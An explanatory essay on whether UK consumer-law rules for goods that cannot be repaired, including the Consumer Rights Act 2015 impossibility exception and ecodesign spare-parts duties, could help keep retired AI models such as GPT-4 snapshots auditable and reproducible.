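# Right to repair and retired AI models: whether UK consumer law offers a way to keep them auditable and reproducible

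## Retired AI models and the comparison with repair law

"Right to repair" refers to laws and proposals that help people keep products working after they break, for instance by requiring manufacturers to keep supplying parts. AI models raise a similar problem because developers regularly retire old ones, and outsiders can then seldom run them to check how they behaved or repeat research that relied on them. UK consumer law has rules for goods that can no longer be repaired, and these rules offer one way to think about models that nobody outside the developer can run.

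A dispute over GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI, shows what is lost when a model is retired. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. One of its tests asked whether a given whole number was prime, and the June version did far worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test contained only primes. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" gets full marks and one that always answers "composite" gets none, though neither can do the arithmetic. On their account, the March version nearly always guessed prime and the June version nearly always guessed composite, so the model's usual answer had changed but its ability had not. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, a news item on the dispute,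 reports that they had tested the models on non-primes. They could do so because both versions were still in service.

In a fuller version of the study, Chen and colleagues use 1,000 numbers, half of them composite, and tell the model to reason step by step. The June version scores 51% because it nearly always answers "composite", and the two sides agree on this. The March version scores 84%, which it could not do by always giving the same answer. The wording of the question may explain the disagreement, since the March version scores only 60% without the instruction to reason step by step.

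The obvious way to find out would be to test the March version on new numbers, using both wordings, but OpenAI shut it down on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. The June version was due to follow on 23 October, and by November it was no longer on OpenAI's list of pending shutdowns. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' answers, so anyone can still read the March version's answers from 2023, but the ordinary route for running new prompts on it has closed. OpenAI tells customers that some of them may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown.

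### What a model consists of

A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the program that uses them predicts text well, and their final values are the model's weights. Running the model requires both the weights and a program that can use them.

A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, for example, is the version of GPT-4 dated 14 March. If the developer trains the model further, the weights change and the result is a new snapshot, even if the product keeps its name. "GPT-4" therefore referred to different snapshots in different months, and a researcher who reports having used "GPT-4" has not identified which one.

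The serving stack is the software and hardware that load a model's weights and answer requests. It adds any standing instructions to the user's text, splits the result into short pieces and runs these through the weights on specialised chips. It then picks the next piece of the answer, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The answer also depends on several settings, such as the temperature, which governs how much chance enters into each pick. Chen and colleagues set the temperature low to make the answers steadier, and left the standing instructions at OpenAI's default. If OpenAI had changed that default, the answers might have changed even with the same weights.

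A developer can remove a setting without retiring the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. Requests to that version now fail if they include the setting, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Repeating an experiment that fixed the temperature would require an older version of the API as well as the older model.

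### Deprecation and retirement

Deprecation is a developer's announcement that it will withdraw a model, which may keep running for some time afterwards. Retirement is when the developer stops serving the model and outsiders can no longer run it. Anthropic uses the words in nearly this way, while OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown". For example, Anthropic deprecated Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026 and retired it on 5 August. In those two months, a researcher could still have finished an experiment or saved a set of answers.

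The interval can be much shorter, and it can be extended. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting Codex, a model for writing computer code, by that Thursday, as AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reported. One group of researchers was halfway through a study of how beginners use such models. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), they write that the withdrawal would have seriously compromised their results. After users complained, OpenAI promised to keep Codex available to researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. The model stayed available until early 2024. The study was saved because the company changed its mind, which is not a secure basis for a research programme.

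A model can also be retired from one channel while remaining available in another. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, its public chat service, on 13 February 2026, but would make no change to the API for the time being. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude models on their own platforms and set their own retirement dates. Outsiders therefore lose all access to a model only when it is no longer available through any channel.

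Retiring a model does not necessarily mean deleting it. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it can bring old models back. Requests to retired models still fail because no serving stack open to the public loads the stored weights.

### Who holds the weights

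The models discussed so far can be reached only through servers run by the developer or a licensed partner. Other models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* defines these categories, and its examples show that versions of the same product can fall into different ones. The February 2024 version of Mistral Large was server-only, and the July 2024 version was open-weight. Developers of open-weight models typically withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can run and test a downloaded model but can't rebuild it from scratch. The paper reserves the term "open-source" for models whose developers publish all the key components.

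The difference is large when a model is retired. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* that nobody can withdraw or remotely alter a copy of the weights already on a university's own machines. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir, Amougou, Kreitz and colleagues (2025) examined why published studies are hard to reproduce. Most of the obstacles they found could affect any study. The only one that came from the language models themselves was deprecation, which arose only with commercial models. The researchers in the Codex episode advised colleagues not to use proprietary models, but acknowledged that the alternatives perform worse and need expensive chips that many groups do not have.

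Because of that expense, many people use open-weight models through somebody else's servers and lose much of the protection. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through one hosting company, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Sarkar concludes that neither he nor a reviewer can now query those four. That is true of that host but too strong in general, since the weights may well survive elsewhere. Even so, a downloaded copy would run on a different serving stack, and its weights might not match the ones the host used. Sarkar, like any customer, had requested each model by name and could not check which weights the host was running.

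### Auditing, re-executing and confirming

People who want old models to stay available want different things from them, and the word "reproducibility" often covers all of these at once.

An audit is an examination of an AI system by someone other than the team that built it. For example, an employer might use a model to sort job applications in 2025, and a rejected applicant might complain of discrimination in 2027. An auditor would want to resubmit the application with a different name or date of birth and see whether the result changes. An archive of the model's 2025 answers would not cover these variants, because nobody submitted them at the time. The auditor would need to run the snapshot itself, in something close to the serving stack the employer used.

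Re-execution requires only running an earlier experiment again on the same snapshot with the same inputs and settings. Dong and colleagues use "reproducibility" in this sense, and they set aside whether the claims that researchers drew from an experiment are sound. A second run need not return the same words. When Sarkar sent identical requests to the same model several times, asking for a list of the rules and conditions in a piece of text, the lists often differed. A second run can show whether the results fall in the same range as before, but it will also repeat any mistake in the design. A perfect re-execution of the primes-only test of GPT-4 would have produced the same lopsided scores, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would still have applied.

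Their objection came from a different kind of work, confirming or refuting a conclusion by other means. This can involve trying new inputs, as they did, testing the same idea on another model, or re-examining saved answers. Some of this is still possible after a model is retired. Sarkar had kept the raw output of 293 runs, so he could compare the models' lists with the correct ones without sending any new requests. The broad conclusion of Chen and colleagues, that a service can change a good deal under an unchanged name, does not depend on GPT-4, and anyone can test it on models now in service. Their narrower claim, that the March version could tell primes from composites, is about one snapshot, so results from other models are not evidence for it.

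Saved answers cannot settle every later question about a retired model. An early version of Sarkar's study described models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu as structurally inaccessible, because nearly all requests to them had failed. Sarkar later suspected that the fault lay in his own software, which cut off any request after sixty seconds. By then the host had retired the models, so he could not test this on them, and his files recorded the failures but held nothing that could explain them. He withdrew the finding with its cause unresolved.

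So these aims need different remedies. An archive of prompts and answers helps to confirm a conclusion, and a developer could keep one cheaply. Re-execution needs the weights, the settings and a working serving stack. An audit needs all of these, plus permission to ask questions the developer did not choose.

### The comparison

A washing machine with a failed control board cannot run until someone supplies a new one, even if every other part works, and the manufacturer usually decides whether anyone can. Similarly, an AI model needs its weights and a serving stack to run, and the developer controls both if the model is available only through its servers. In both cases, people outside the company depend on something only the company can provide, and it may have commercial reasons to stop providing it.

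Under UK consumer law, a buyer of faulty goods can have them repaired or replaced, but cannot insist on a remedy that is impossible. That exception is an immediate problem for adapting the law to help auditors, because a retired model looks like a machine whose parts are no longer available.

The comparison is imperfect in ways that matter to the argument. Control boards can run out, and once the factory has scrapped its tools, it cannot make more. Model weights do not wear out, and a copy costs little more than the storage it occupies. If the developer has kept the weights, an auditor needs only the developer's consent and the labour and computing power to run the model, so it may be wrong to call access impossible.

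Replacement also works differently for AI models than for appliances. The owner of a broken washing machine will normally be content with a new one. When OpenAI shut down the March version of GPT-4, it recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 instead, which is sensible advice for a business that wants its software to keep working. But anyone who wants to know what the March version did, such as an auditor, needs that version with its faults intact. The auditor may also never have been a customer, whereas a buyer's claim to a repair rests on having bought something.

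The comparison between retired models and unrepairable goods is an argument to test, not a description of existing law. It could fail for several reasons, including that the auditor has not bought the model, and that a retired model is a file its owner declines to load rather than a part that no longer exists. It is also unclear whether a right that ends when the supply ends can help people who need a retired model, or whether it is mainly useful as an example of what a better rule would have to avoid.

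## What the Consumer Rights Act 2015 says when a repair is impossible

The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* is the main UK statute on what businesses owe to the individuals who buy from them. It gives a buyer of faulty goods several remedies in a set order, with repair in the middle. If repair and replacement are both impossible, the buyer can claim money instead.

### Who can claim, and against whom

A buyer has these remedies only if the goods did not conform to the contract, for example because they were not of satisfactory quality (section 9) or did not match the seller's description (section 11). Satisfactory quality includes durability, but how long goods should last depends on the price and other circumstances. The government's *Consumer Rights Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) give the example of a very cheap kettle that stops working after four years. The buyer may have no claim, because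 a reasonable person might not expect it to last that long.

The fault must also have been there when the seller delivered the goods, even if only as a hidden weakness. The Department for Business, Innovation & Skills' guidance for businesses, *Consumer Rights Act* (2015), gives the example of a washing machine that breaks because the owner left coins in a pocket. The seller owes no repair because the machine was sound on delivery. The buyer cannot claim for ordinary wear and tear either. Under section 19, if a fault appears within six months, the seller normally has to prove that it was not there on delivery. After six months, the buyer has to prove that it was, which may take an expert's report, according to the consumer organisation Which? in its guide *Consumer Rights Act 2015*. The buyer has six years to go to court, or five in Scotland, but goods do not have to last that long.

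The consumer's claim is against the business that sold the goods, which the Act calls the trader. The manufacturer is not responsible under the sales contract, as Bromley Council's *Understand what your obligations are when a consumer buys goods from you* explains. The trader can send a faulty machine to the manufacturer or a specialist, but it remains responsible for the result and pays for the work.

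The shop owes the buyer a repair, but the manufacturer usually decides whether the parts are available. If they run out, the shop may have a claim against its own supplier, but the buyer cannot use the Act to make the manufacturer produce more. An AI developer that sells access to its own model is both the seller and the manufacturer, so it could not blame another company for ending the supply.

### The order of remedies

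Section 19(3) lists the remedies a buyer has when their statutory rights under a goods contract are not met. Under the short-term right to reject (sections 20 and 22), a buyer can return faulty goods for a full refund within the first 30 days. The period is shorter for perishable goods, and it pauses while the seller carries out a repair or replacement.

A buyer who misses that deadline, or prefers to keep the goods, can ask for a repair or a replacement under section 23. The seller must provide it within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience to the buyer, and must pay for labour, materials and postage. A replacement would usually be the same make and model. If the seller can't supply one, it may offer something else, but the buyer doesn't have to accept an alternative and can't demand one. On this approach, GPT-5 would not count as a replacement for the March version of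 GPT-4.

The seller cannot choose to pay money instead of carrying out a remedy that is possible. The Department for Business, Innovation & Skills gives the example of a customer who bought a bed for £200 in a half-price sale. The shop would rather refund the £200 than supply another bed now worth £400. If the customer wants a replacement, the shop must provide one unless a repair would be cheaper and just as effective, in which case it can insist on the repair.

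Section 24 gives the buyer a choice of two money remedies, a price reduction or the final right to reject. The buyer can use one of them if one attempt at repair or replacement has failed to put the goods right, or if the seller has taken too long or caused significant inconvenience. Section 24(5)(b) also allows this if section 23(3) prevents the buyer from requiring either a repair or a replacement.

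### The wording of the exception

Under section 23(3), a buyer cannot require a repair or a replacement if that remedy "is impossible" or "is disproportionate compared to the other of those remedies". The Act does not define "impossible". Under section 23(4), one remedy is disproportionate if it would cost the seller unreasonably more than the other, taking into account what the goods would be worth without the fault, how serious the fault is, and whether the other remedy would significantly inconvenience the buyer.

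Section 23(8) of the Act defines repairing goods that do not conform to the contract as "making them conform". This definition specifies the result but not the method. A technician who reconditions a washing machine's failed control board, or replaces it with one from a scrapped machine, has repaired the washing machine if it then meets the standard the buyer was owed. A used board might not meet that standard if it is likely to fail again soon. Even so, a seller relying on impossibility should have to show more than that the manufacturer has no new boards left.

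The Act never mentions spare parts. The closest reference is in section 23(2), which lists "materials" among the costs the seller must bear. In a dispute described in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5337234*, a firm called AML told a car owner in 2024 that manufacturers and suppliers had obligations under the Act concerning the availability of spare parts, but no provision on repair imposes such a duty on manufacturers. A buyer could try to argue that an expensive machine was never of satisfactory quality if no spare parts were available for it, since the Act's list of relevant factors is open-ended. But neither the explanatory notes nor the government guidance gives an example of this, and the argument would be hard to win for a machine that worked well until it broke.

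### What counts as impossible

Examples of impossibility have to come from commentators. Willett, in *Remedies in the Consumer Rights Act 2015*, suggests that a repair might be impossible if the goods have been destroyed or are otherwise beyond repair. A replacement is impossible if the item is unique, such as a work of art. These clear cases leave open what happens when the goods are intact except for a missing component.

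EU law offers a more general test. The *Directive on common rules promoting the repair of goods* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) requires manufacturers of certain products to repair them even when the seller is not liable, unless repair is impossible. According to Recital 24, in the directive's explanatory preamble, this means "factually or legally impossible", so a manufacturer should not be able to refuse for purely economic reasons, such as the cost of spare parts.

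The UK has not adopted this directive, and its courts do not have to follow it. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, they may take account of EU measures made after 2020 where these are relevant. Recital 24 has some relevance because the same test appears in a 1999 directive on consumer sales, and the recital refers to national courts that already apply it. The *Consumer Rights Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* confirm that sections 19, 23 and 24 implement Article 3 of that directive. A UK judge could therefore find the recital persuasive, but could also decline to use a 2024 text about manufacturers to interpret a 2015 statute about sellers.

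If a UK court accepted this distinction between cost and impossibility, running a retired model again would not count as impossible just because it was expensive, provided the developer still had the weights.

It is also unclear whether a repair must be impossible for the particular seller or for anybody. Ireland's *Consumer Rights Act 2022* (2022) prevents a buyer from choosing a remedy that would be "impossible for the trader to carry out", but the UK Act says only "impossible". Which meaning applies would matter to a small shop that cannot get a part which the manufacturer still keeps for its own repair centres. The government's guidance says sellers can pass a repair to the manufacturer or a specialist, which suggests that a shop should at least ask them before it calls a repair impossible.

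### When the missing thing is a part

The most direct support for treating a repair as impossible when parts are unavailable comes from Ireland's consumer regulator, the CCPC. In *What is your 'right to repair' for damaged products?*, it explains the EU rules that began to apply to manufacturers on 31 July 2026. It gives the example of a washing machine that has stopped spinning properly after several years of normal use. If the manufacturer inspects the machine and finds that essential parts are no longer available, it can refuse the repair as "genuinely impossible" and may offer a refurbished machine instead.

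That is sensible, but it is a regulator's guidance on a different duty in another country, so it does not establish what section 23(3) means. It also does not specify how thoroughly anyone must search before concluding that a part is unavailable.

The closest UK guidance on impossible repairs concerns replacements. Bromley Council advises that if a customer insists on a replacement for an item that is out of production and out of stock, the shop can offer a repair, a price reduction or a chance to reject the goods instead. The council evidently considers a replacement impossible in that case. It would be odd to treat a discontinued, out-of-stock component differently if the machine cannot be repaired without it.

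The position is different when a shortage is temporary. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4172229*, one of the speakers in a hot tub failed in mid-January 2021. The merchant ordered a replacement at once but did not receive it until 8 April. A member of the ombudsman's staff had decided this was too long. The ombudsman disagreed, because the merchant depended on another company for parts and there was a global shortage, which should count in deciding how long is reasonable. The ombudsman also noted that the main purpose of a hot tub is to sit in it.

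While a part is on order, the buyer keeps the right to a repair but may have to wait a reasonable time for it. If the delay becomes unreasonable, the buyer can move to the money remedies without proving that the repair is impossible. The exact meaning of "impossible" therefore matters less, because a seller who says for months that a board may turn up will probably end up in the same position as one who admits that there are none.

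### Why a high cost is not enough

A seller who accepts that a repair is possible has very little scope under section 23 to refuse it because it would cost more than the goods are worth. The section compares the cost of a repair only with the cost of a replacement, and vice versa. If ten minutes of sanding would fix a sticking drawer in a £700 chest of drawers, the seller can refuse to replace the chest. But the consumer's convenience can justify the more expensive remedy. In Willett's example, a repair would cost £100 and a replacement £50. The repair might be disproportionate, but not if the goods are everyday necessities and the replacement would take a long time to arrive.

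In two German cases known together as Weber and Putz, the EU's highest court considered what happens when only one remedy is possible. Jürgen Wittmer had bought polished tiles for €1,382.27 and laid about two-thirds of them before he noticed dark marks. An expert found that the marks could not be removed and that the only remedy was to replace all the tiles, at an estimated cost of €5,830.57. Ingrid Putz had bought a dishwasher for €367. After she had it installed, it turned out to be faulty and beyond repair. The sellers did not want to pay for removing the faulty goods and installing new ones.

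The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Arrêt dans les affaires jointes C-65/09 et C-87/09* (2011), ruled that a seller cannot refuse the only possible remedy because of its cost. The 1999 directive defined a disproportionate remedy by comparison with the alternative remedy, so a seller cannot raise that objection when only one is possible. According to *Replacement of non-conform goods* (2011), a legal blog post on the judgment, the court also relied on the priority the directive gave to performing the contract over refunding the buyer. However, the court allowed national courts to limit the seller's share of the removal and installation costs to a proportionate amount. A buyer who would then have to pay the rest can ask for a price reduction or cancel the contract instead.

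This ruling carries more weight in UK law than recital 24. EU judgments from before the end of 2020 generally still bind UK courts when they interpret legislation that implemented EU law, although the higher appeal courts can depart from them. The EU's 2019 directive, which replaced the 1999 one, changed the rule by allowing a seller to refuse both remedies if the cost would be disproportionate in all the circumstances. The UK has not adopted that change, and the words "compared to the other" in section 23 lead to the court's result even without EU law.

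Consumer advice is sometimes less precise than the statute. Which? lists a repair or replacement cost that is disproportionate to the value of the goods as a ground for a refund, but under section 23(4) that value is only one factor in comparing the two remedies. Bromley Council describes the money remedies as available when both repair and replacement are impossible or disproportionate, although the two can't both be disproportionate, because each is judged against the other. If one is impossible, then under Weber and Putz the seller can't refuse the other on cost. A buyer is therefore limited to the money remedies from the outset only when both repair and replacement are impossible.

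### A shortage that somebody caused

Parts often run out because a company decided to stop making them. It seems unfair for a business to end the supply and then claim that a repair is impossible. But the Act has no rule on this, and neither Weber and Putz nor the UK government's guidance deals with it, so the point appears to be unsettled.

The wording of section 23(3) favours the seller, because it applies if a remedy "is impossible", whatever the cause. A court order to fit a board that nobody has would also be futile, however badly the shop had behaved. In the buyer's favour, courts are generally reluctant in contract cases to let people profit from their own wrongdoing. A court might rely on that principle against a seller who destroyed its last boards after a customer had asked for a repair, but it could at most award money, which the buyer can claim anyway.

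If the manufacturer caused the shortage, the buyer's position is weaker still, because the shop has done nothing wrong and the manufacturer owes the buyer nothing under these sections. The shop must still compensate the buyer for a machine it can't repair, however. In Weber and Putz, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a seller who delivers faulty goods has failed to perform the contract properly and must bear the consequences, even if it was not to blame.

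The exception therefore gives a manufacturer no reason to keep making parts. When parts run out, the shop bears the cost first, and whether the manufacturer bears any of it depends on the contracts between them. Laws that require manufacturers to supply parts for a fixed period address this directly.

### A discontinued washing machine

Suppose someone buys a new washing machine for £400 and its control board fails after two years. The manufacturer has discontinued both the board and the model. No shop or warehouse has either in stock, and no specialist can repair the failed board or find a used one.

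Because more than six months have passed since delivery, the buyer must first prove that the machine did not conform to the contract when the shop delivered it. An engineer's report of a badly soldered joint on the board would be good evidence of a hidden defect. If the board failed because of a power surge, the buyer has no claim against the shop, even though parts are scarce.

The 30-day period for short-term rejection has long passed, so if the engineer finds a defect, the buyer asks for a repair. The shop can refuse under section 23(3) if a court accepts that the lack of any usable board makes the repair impossible. It can also refuse a replacement as impossible, since the model no longer exists. The shop may offer a different washing machine, but the buyer can refuse it.

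Because the buyer can require neither remedy, section 24 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* applies. The buyer can return the machine and claim a refund, which the shop may reduce to account for two years of use. The Act has no formula for the deduction. One simple method is to spread the price over the machine's expected life. If that is eight years, the buyer has had a quarter of it, so the deduction is £100 and the refund is £300. If a court thought six years was more realistic, the deduction would be about £133 and the refund about £267.

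The Department for Business, Innovation & Skills advises sellers to consider how much the buyer used the goods, so spreading the deduction evenly over time is only a starting point. In its example of a £1,500 mobility scooter used frequently for 14 months, the seller deducts £350 for wear and tear. Someone who had used a lawnmower only a handful of times in nine months would face a small deduction. The seller cannot simply pay the second-hand value of the goods, so the refund for a two-year-old washing machine is not reduced to £120 just because similar machines sell for that amount.

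If the board had failed in the fourth month, the shop would have had to prove that the machine was sound on delivery. If it could not, the buyer would have got back the full £400, because sellers can't deduct anything for use in the first six months, except on motor vehicles.

The buyer could instead keep the machine and ask for a price reduction of up to the full price. This is more useful when the goods still partly work than when, like a washing machine that will not start, they have little value to their owner except as scrap. The department's guidance gives the example of a combined music player and digital radio whose FM function does not work and which the seller can neither repair nor replace. The owner may want to keep it for its other functions and get back the difference in value.

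As well as the refund, the buyer may be able to claim damages for further losses, such as clothes that the fault ruined, but cannot recover twice for the same loss. A court also has discretion to order the seller to perform the contract, which is known in England as specific performance. It will not normally do so when money is an adequate remedy. Money is usually adequate unless the goods are unique, because the buyer can put it towards a substitute, as the owner of the broken washing machine can with the £300. An auditor has no substitute for a retired model, but could not ask for the order without a contract to enforce.

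## Laws that require manufacturers to keep spare parts

The Consumer Rights Act determines what the shop owes the buyer when a machine needs a part that nobody supplies, but it doesn't make the part available again. Separate rules aim to keep parts available, and the main ones in Great Britain are in *The Ecodesign for Energy-Related Products and Energy Information Regulations 2021* (2021). Ecodesign rules set standards for how much energy products use and how easily people can repair them. These Regulations include a parts duty, which requires manufacturers to keep supplying certain spare parts for a fixed number of years after they discontinue a model.

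### Which products and which parts

The Regulations cover household dishwashers, washing machines, washer-dryers, fridges and freezers. They also cover televisions and other displays, electric motors, welding equipment, and the chilled cabinets and vending machines that shops use. A comparison of British and EU law in Which?'s *State of disrepair* omits welding equipment from the British list, but the Regulations have a chapter on it, which excludes low-power arc welders meant for amateurs. The Regulations don't cover smartphones, tablets or tumble dryers. They also exclude household appliances that went on the market before July 2021, if they met the EU standards of the time.

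The details vary by product. The rules for dishwashers and welding equipment show the main differences:

| Product | Examples of parts | Who can order them | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwashers | Pumps, motor, heating elements, circuit boards, software and firmware | Professional repairers | Seven years after the last unit of the model goes on the market |
| Dishwashers | Door seals and hinges, filters, racks, spray arms | Professional repairers and owners | Ten years after the last unit of the model goes on the market |
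| Welding equipment | Power sources, control panels, welding torches, batteries, software and firmware | Professional repairers | Ten years after the manufacturer produces the last unit of the model |

The two dishwasher lists probably differ because anyone can slide in a new rack, but replacing a heating element means working on mains electrics. It is a little odd that the simple parts must stay available for three years longer than the ones the machine cannot run without. In the ninth year, the manufacturer must still supply owners with a new cutlery basket, but no longer has to supply a circuit board.

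Both products have software and firmware on their lists. Firmware is the program stored in a machine's chips. In a dishwasher, it controls when the pump starts and how hot the water gets, and a new circuit board will not work without it. The Regulations therefore treat firmware as a part, with the same minimum period and delivery deadline as a pump. The Regulations do not specify which version the manufacturer must supply, so a later version that makes the machine work would presumably be enough.

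A separate rule protects owners of welding equipment who want to keep the software version they have. If an owner rejects an update, the equipment's performance must not change as a result. An update must not increase the equipment's energy consumption unless the owner agrees beforehand.

### When the period starts and ends

The period depends on when the manufacturer stops supplying the model, not on when an owner bought the machine. If a manufacturer puts the first unit of a dishwasher model on the market in January 2022 and the last in December 2025, it must supply circuit boards until at least December 2032 and door seals until at least December 2035. Someone who bought one of the first machines can count on a supply of boards for nearly eleven years, while someone who buys a leftover machine from a shop in December 2027 can count on five.

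A unit generally goes on the market when the manufacturer or importer first supplies it for distribution or use, so time in a shop's stockroom uses up part of the required spare-parts period before the buyer gets the unit. For welding equipment, the period starts even earlier, while the last unit is still in the factory.

### Who must supply the parts, and how

The dishwasher rules in the 2021 Regulations bind "manufacturers, authorised representatives or importers". Including importers matters because many appliances come from abroad, and a British regulator can more easily act against a company in Britain. These companies must deliver a part within 15 working days of receiving the order, but for parts on the professional list, the deadline applies only to orders from repairers who have registered with the company. They must also publish the lists of parts on a free website and explain how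 to order them.

The manufacturer must also design the dishwasher so that a repairer can replace the listed parts with common tools and without permanent damage. It must give registered repairers wiring diagrams, fault codes, instructions for installing software, and an explanation of how to read any failure records stored in the machine. It can first ask them for proof of technical competence and insurance. It has five working days to accept or refuse a registration, and then one working day to answer each request for information. Any fee for this information must be reasonable and proportionate, but the Regulations put no such limit on the price of the parts.

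The parts duty is much easier to apply than the impossibility exception. To decide whether a repair is impossible, a court may need evidence about warehouse stock, specialist repairers and second-hand boards. An inspector enforcing the parts duty only has to check whether a part is on the list, whether the fixed period is still running, and whether the named supplier can deliver. The manufacturer also knows its obligations from the start, so it can make enough boards to last the full period before it closes the production line. But the duty is somewhat inflexible, because the part that fails may not be on the list, and the period ends even if many machines are still in use.

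If the washing machine discussed earlier, whose control board failed after two years, had been a dishwasher, the duty would have changed the outcome. Circuit boards are on the dishwasher list, so a manufacturer that had none left after two years would have broken the law. The repairer who orders the board does not have to prove that the fault was there on delivery, and the owner need not have bought the machine themselves. But the Regulations provide no compensation for an owner whose part never arrives. The market surveillance authority is the public body that tests products, checks compliance and enforces the rules.

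The final part of the 2021 Regulations also requires the government to review the rules and publish its conclusions. The deadline was 14 November 2026 for welding equipment and is 25 December 2027 for dishwashers, washing machines and fridges.

### The EU's duty to repair

A duty to keep spare parts still leaves the owner to find a repairer. The EU's repair directive goes further by making manufacturers of certain products responsible for repairing them. Member states had to apply it from 31 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods*. The duty covers misuse, accidental damage and ordinary wear and tear, according to the CCPC (2026). The manufacturer would therefore have to repair the washing machine damaged by coins, though it could charge a reasonable price.

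The obligation covers only products that other EU laws require to be repairable. The directive lists these laws in an annex, and the CCPC counts 11 types of product that they now cover, from fridges and phones to e-bikes. The manufacturer's duty to repair goes no further than the relevant product law, so if that law requires spare parts only for certain components, the manufacturer has to repair only those. According to the directive's preamble, this limit is meant to avoid overburdening manufacturers and to confine the duty to goods that are repairable by design.

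Unlike the British Regulations, the directive also regulates price. A manufacturer that supplies parts for the listed products must charge a reasonable price "that does not deter repair", and must publish indicative prices for typical repairs. The price of a repair can cover labour, parts, overheads and a customary profit margin. However, the preamble treats a price as reasonable if it is not intentionally set to deter consumers. A reasonable price could therefore still exceed that of a cheap new machine, so the owner may well decide against the repair.

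Manufacturers must not use contract terms, hardware or software to impede repairs. For example, a manufacturer could not normally program a machine to reject a safe second-hand part. There is an exception for "legitimate and objective factors", including the protection of intellectual property. This exception could matter a lot for software, because copyright protects most of it and a manufacturer might argue that copyright alone justifies restricting access to a program.

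The duty to repair lasts only as long as the period set by the product rules behind it. If those rules require a manufacturer to keep a part for seven years after the last unit goes on the market, the manufacturer does not have to carry out repairs that need that part in the eighth year. The directive also lets manufacturers stop making a product whenever they like, provided they keep supplying any parts the product rules require.

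The CCPC advises that a manufacturer can refuse a repair when parts are unavailable, but the Irish government's *Right to Repair Directive* points out that manufacturers are expected to keep parts available under the ecodesign rules. The two are consistent if the period for which parts must be kept has ended. If it has not, a manufacturer with no parts has probably broken the ecodesign rules, but the directive does not specify whether it can still refuse the repair as impossible. In practice, the owner may only be able to hope that a regulator penalises the manufacturer.

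### Where the EU rules apply in the UK

The law firm SHMA's *The EU Right to Repair Directive* confirms that the UK does not have to adopt the directive. The directive does apply to British companies that sell into the EU, according to another firm's guide, Lewis Silkin's *What does the Right to Repair Directive mean for your business* (2026). A British manufacturer may therefore owe a repair to a customer in Dublin but not to one in Leeds. In December 2025, an MP or peer asked whether the government planned to align UK law with the directive. The environment minister Mary Creagh did not commit to doing so, but replied that the government was looking for opportunities to learn from international best practice, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Consumer Goods* (2025).

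The 2021 Regulations do not extend to Northern Ireland, because EU ecodesign rules apply instead under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement that keeps many EU rules on goods in force there. Which? treats Northern Ireland as covered by the repair directive too, but that is less certain. The Windsor Framework lists the EU laws that apply, and the government's statement that the ecodesign rules are among them does not establish that the repair directive is.

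### Software updates for smartphones

The EU's rules for smartphones and tablets have applied since 20 June 2025. The UK's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero summarised them in its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2023). Operating system upgrades must be available for at least five years, and critical spare parts until seven years after the manufacturer stops selling the model. Professional repairers must also have access, on equal terms, to any software or firmware needed to replace a part. The department confirms that the rules apply in Northern Ireland and that Great Britain has no equivalent.

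A duty to provide updates differs from a duty to provide spare parts. A manufacturer can make circuit boards in advance and store them, but it has to keep writing and testing updates. Each update also replaces the earlier software, so the rule, which is meant to keep the phone useful and secure, would not help someone who wanted to examine how the phone behaved when it was new.

### How well the rules have worked

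Which? surveyed 1,416 homeowners in 2024 about the last time one of their large appliances broke down. Half had not tried to have it repaired. Of those who had tried, 10% (roughly 70 people) said that a lack of spare parts had prevented the repair, as did 6% of those who had not. Almost half of the people whose attempt had failed mentioned the cost of repair compared with a replacement.

These figures suggest that price is a larger obstacle than missing parts, but they do not prove it, because the 10% is a share of everyone who attempted a repair and the "almost half" is a share of those who failed. If only a fifth of attempts had failed, the two obstacles would have affected about the same number of people. The survey also cannot show how much the parts duty helped, since some of the appliances were probably too old to be covered.

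The prices Which? collected are stronger evidence. A new pump motor for a £449 Samsung dishwasher cost £131 from Samsung's spares website, and Samsung's recommended call-out charge was £149, a total of £280 before paying for the repair itself. One repair firm quoted an average of about £300 for this kind of job, while the cheapest full-sized dishwasher that Which? recommended cost £289. Another firm quoted an average of £353 to replace a washing machine motor, and recommended new machines started at £399. Many owners would rather pay the extra £46 for a new machine than repair one that might soon develop another fault.

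In June 2025, Which? surveyed 126 members of its panel who had tried to repair an appliance since the British rules began in 2021. Of those who tried to repair a washer-dryer, 58% said parts were difficult to find, while 56% of those who tried to repair a television said parts were easy to get. These percentages are only a rough guide because so few people answered about each product. One respondent's four-year-old Beko dishwasher had stopped emptying. Parts were available, as the rules intended, but they were expensive, so the repairer advised against the job and the owner bought a new machine.

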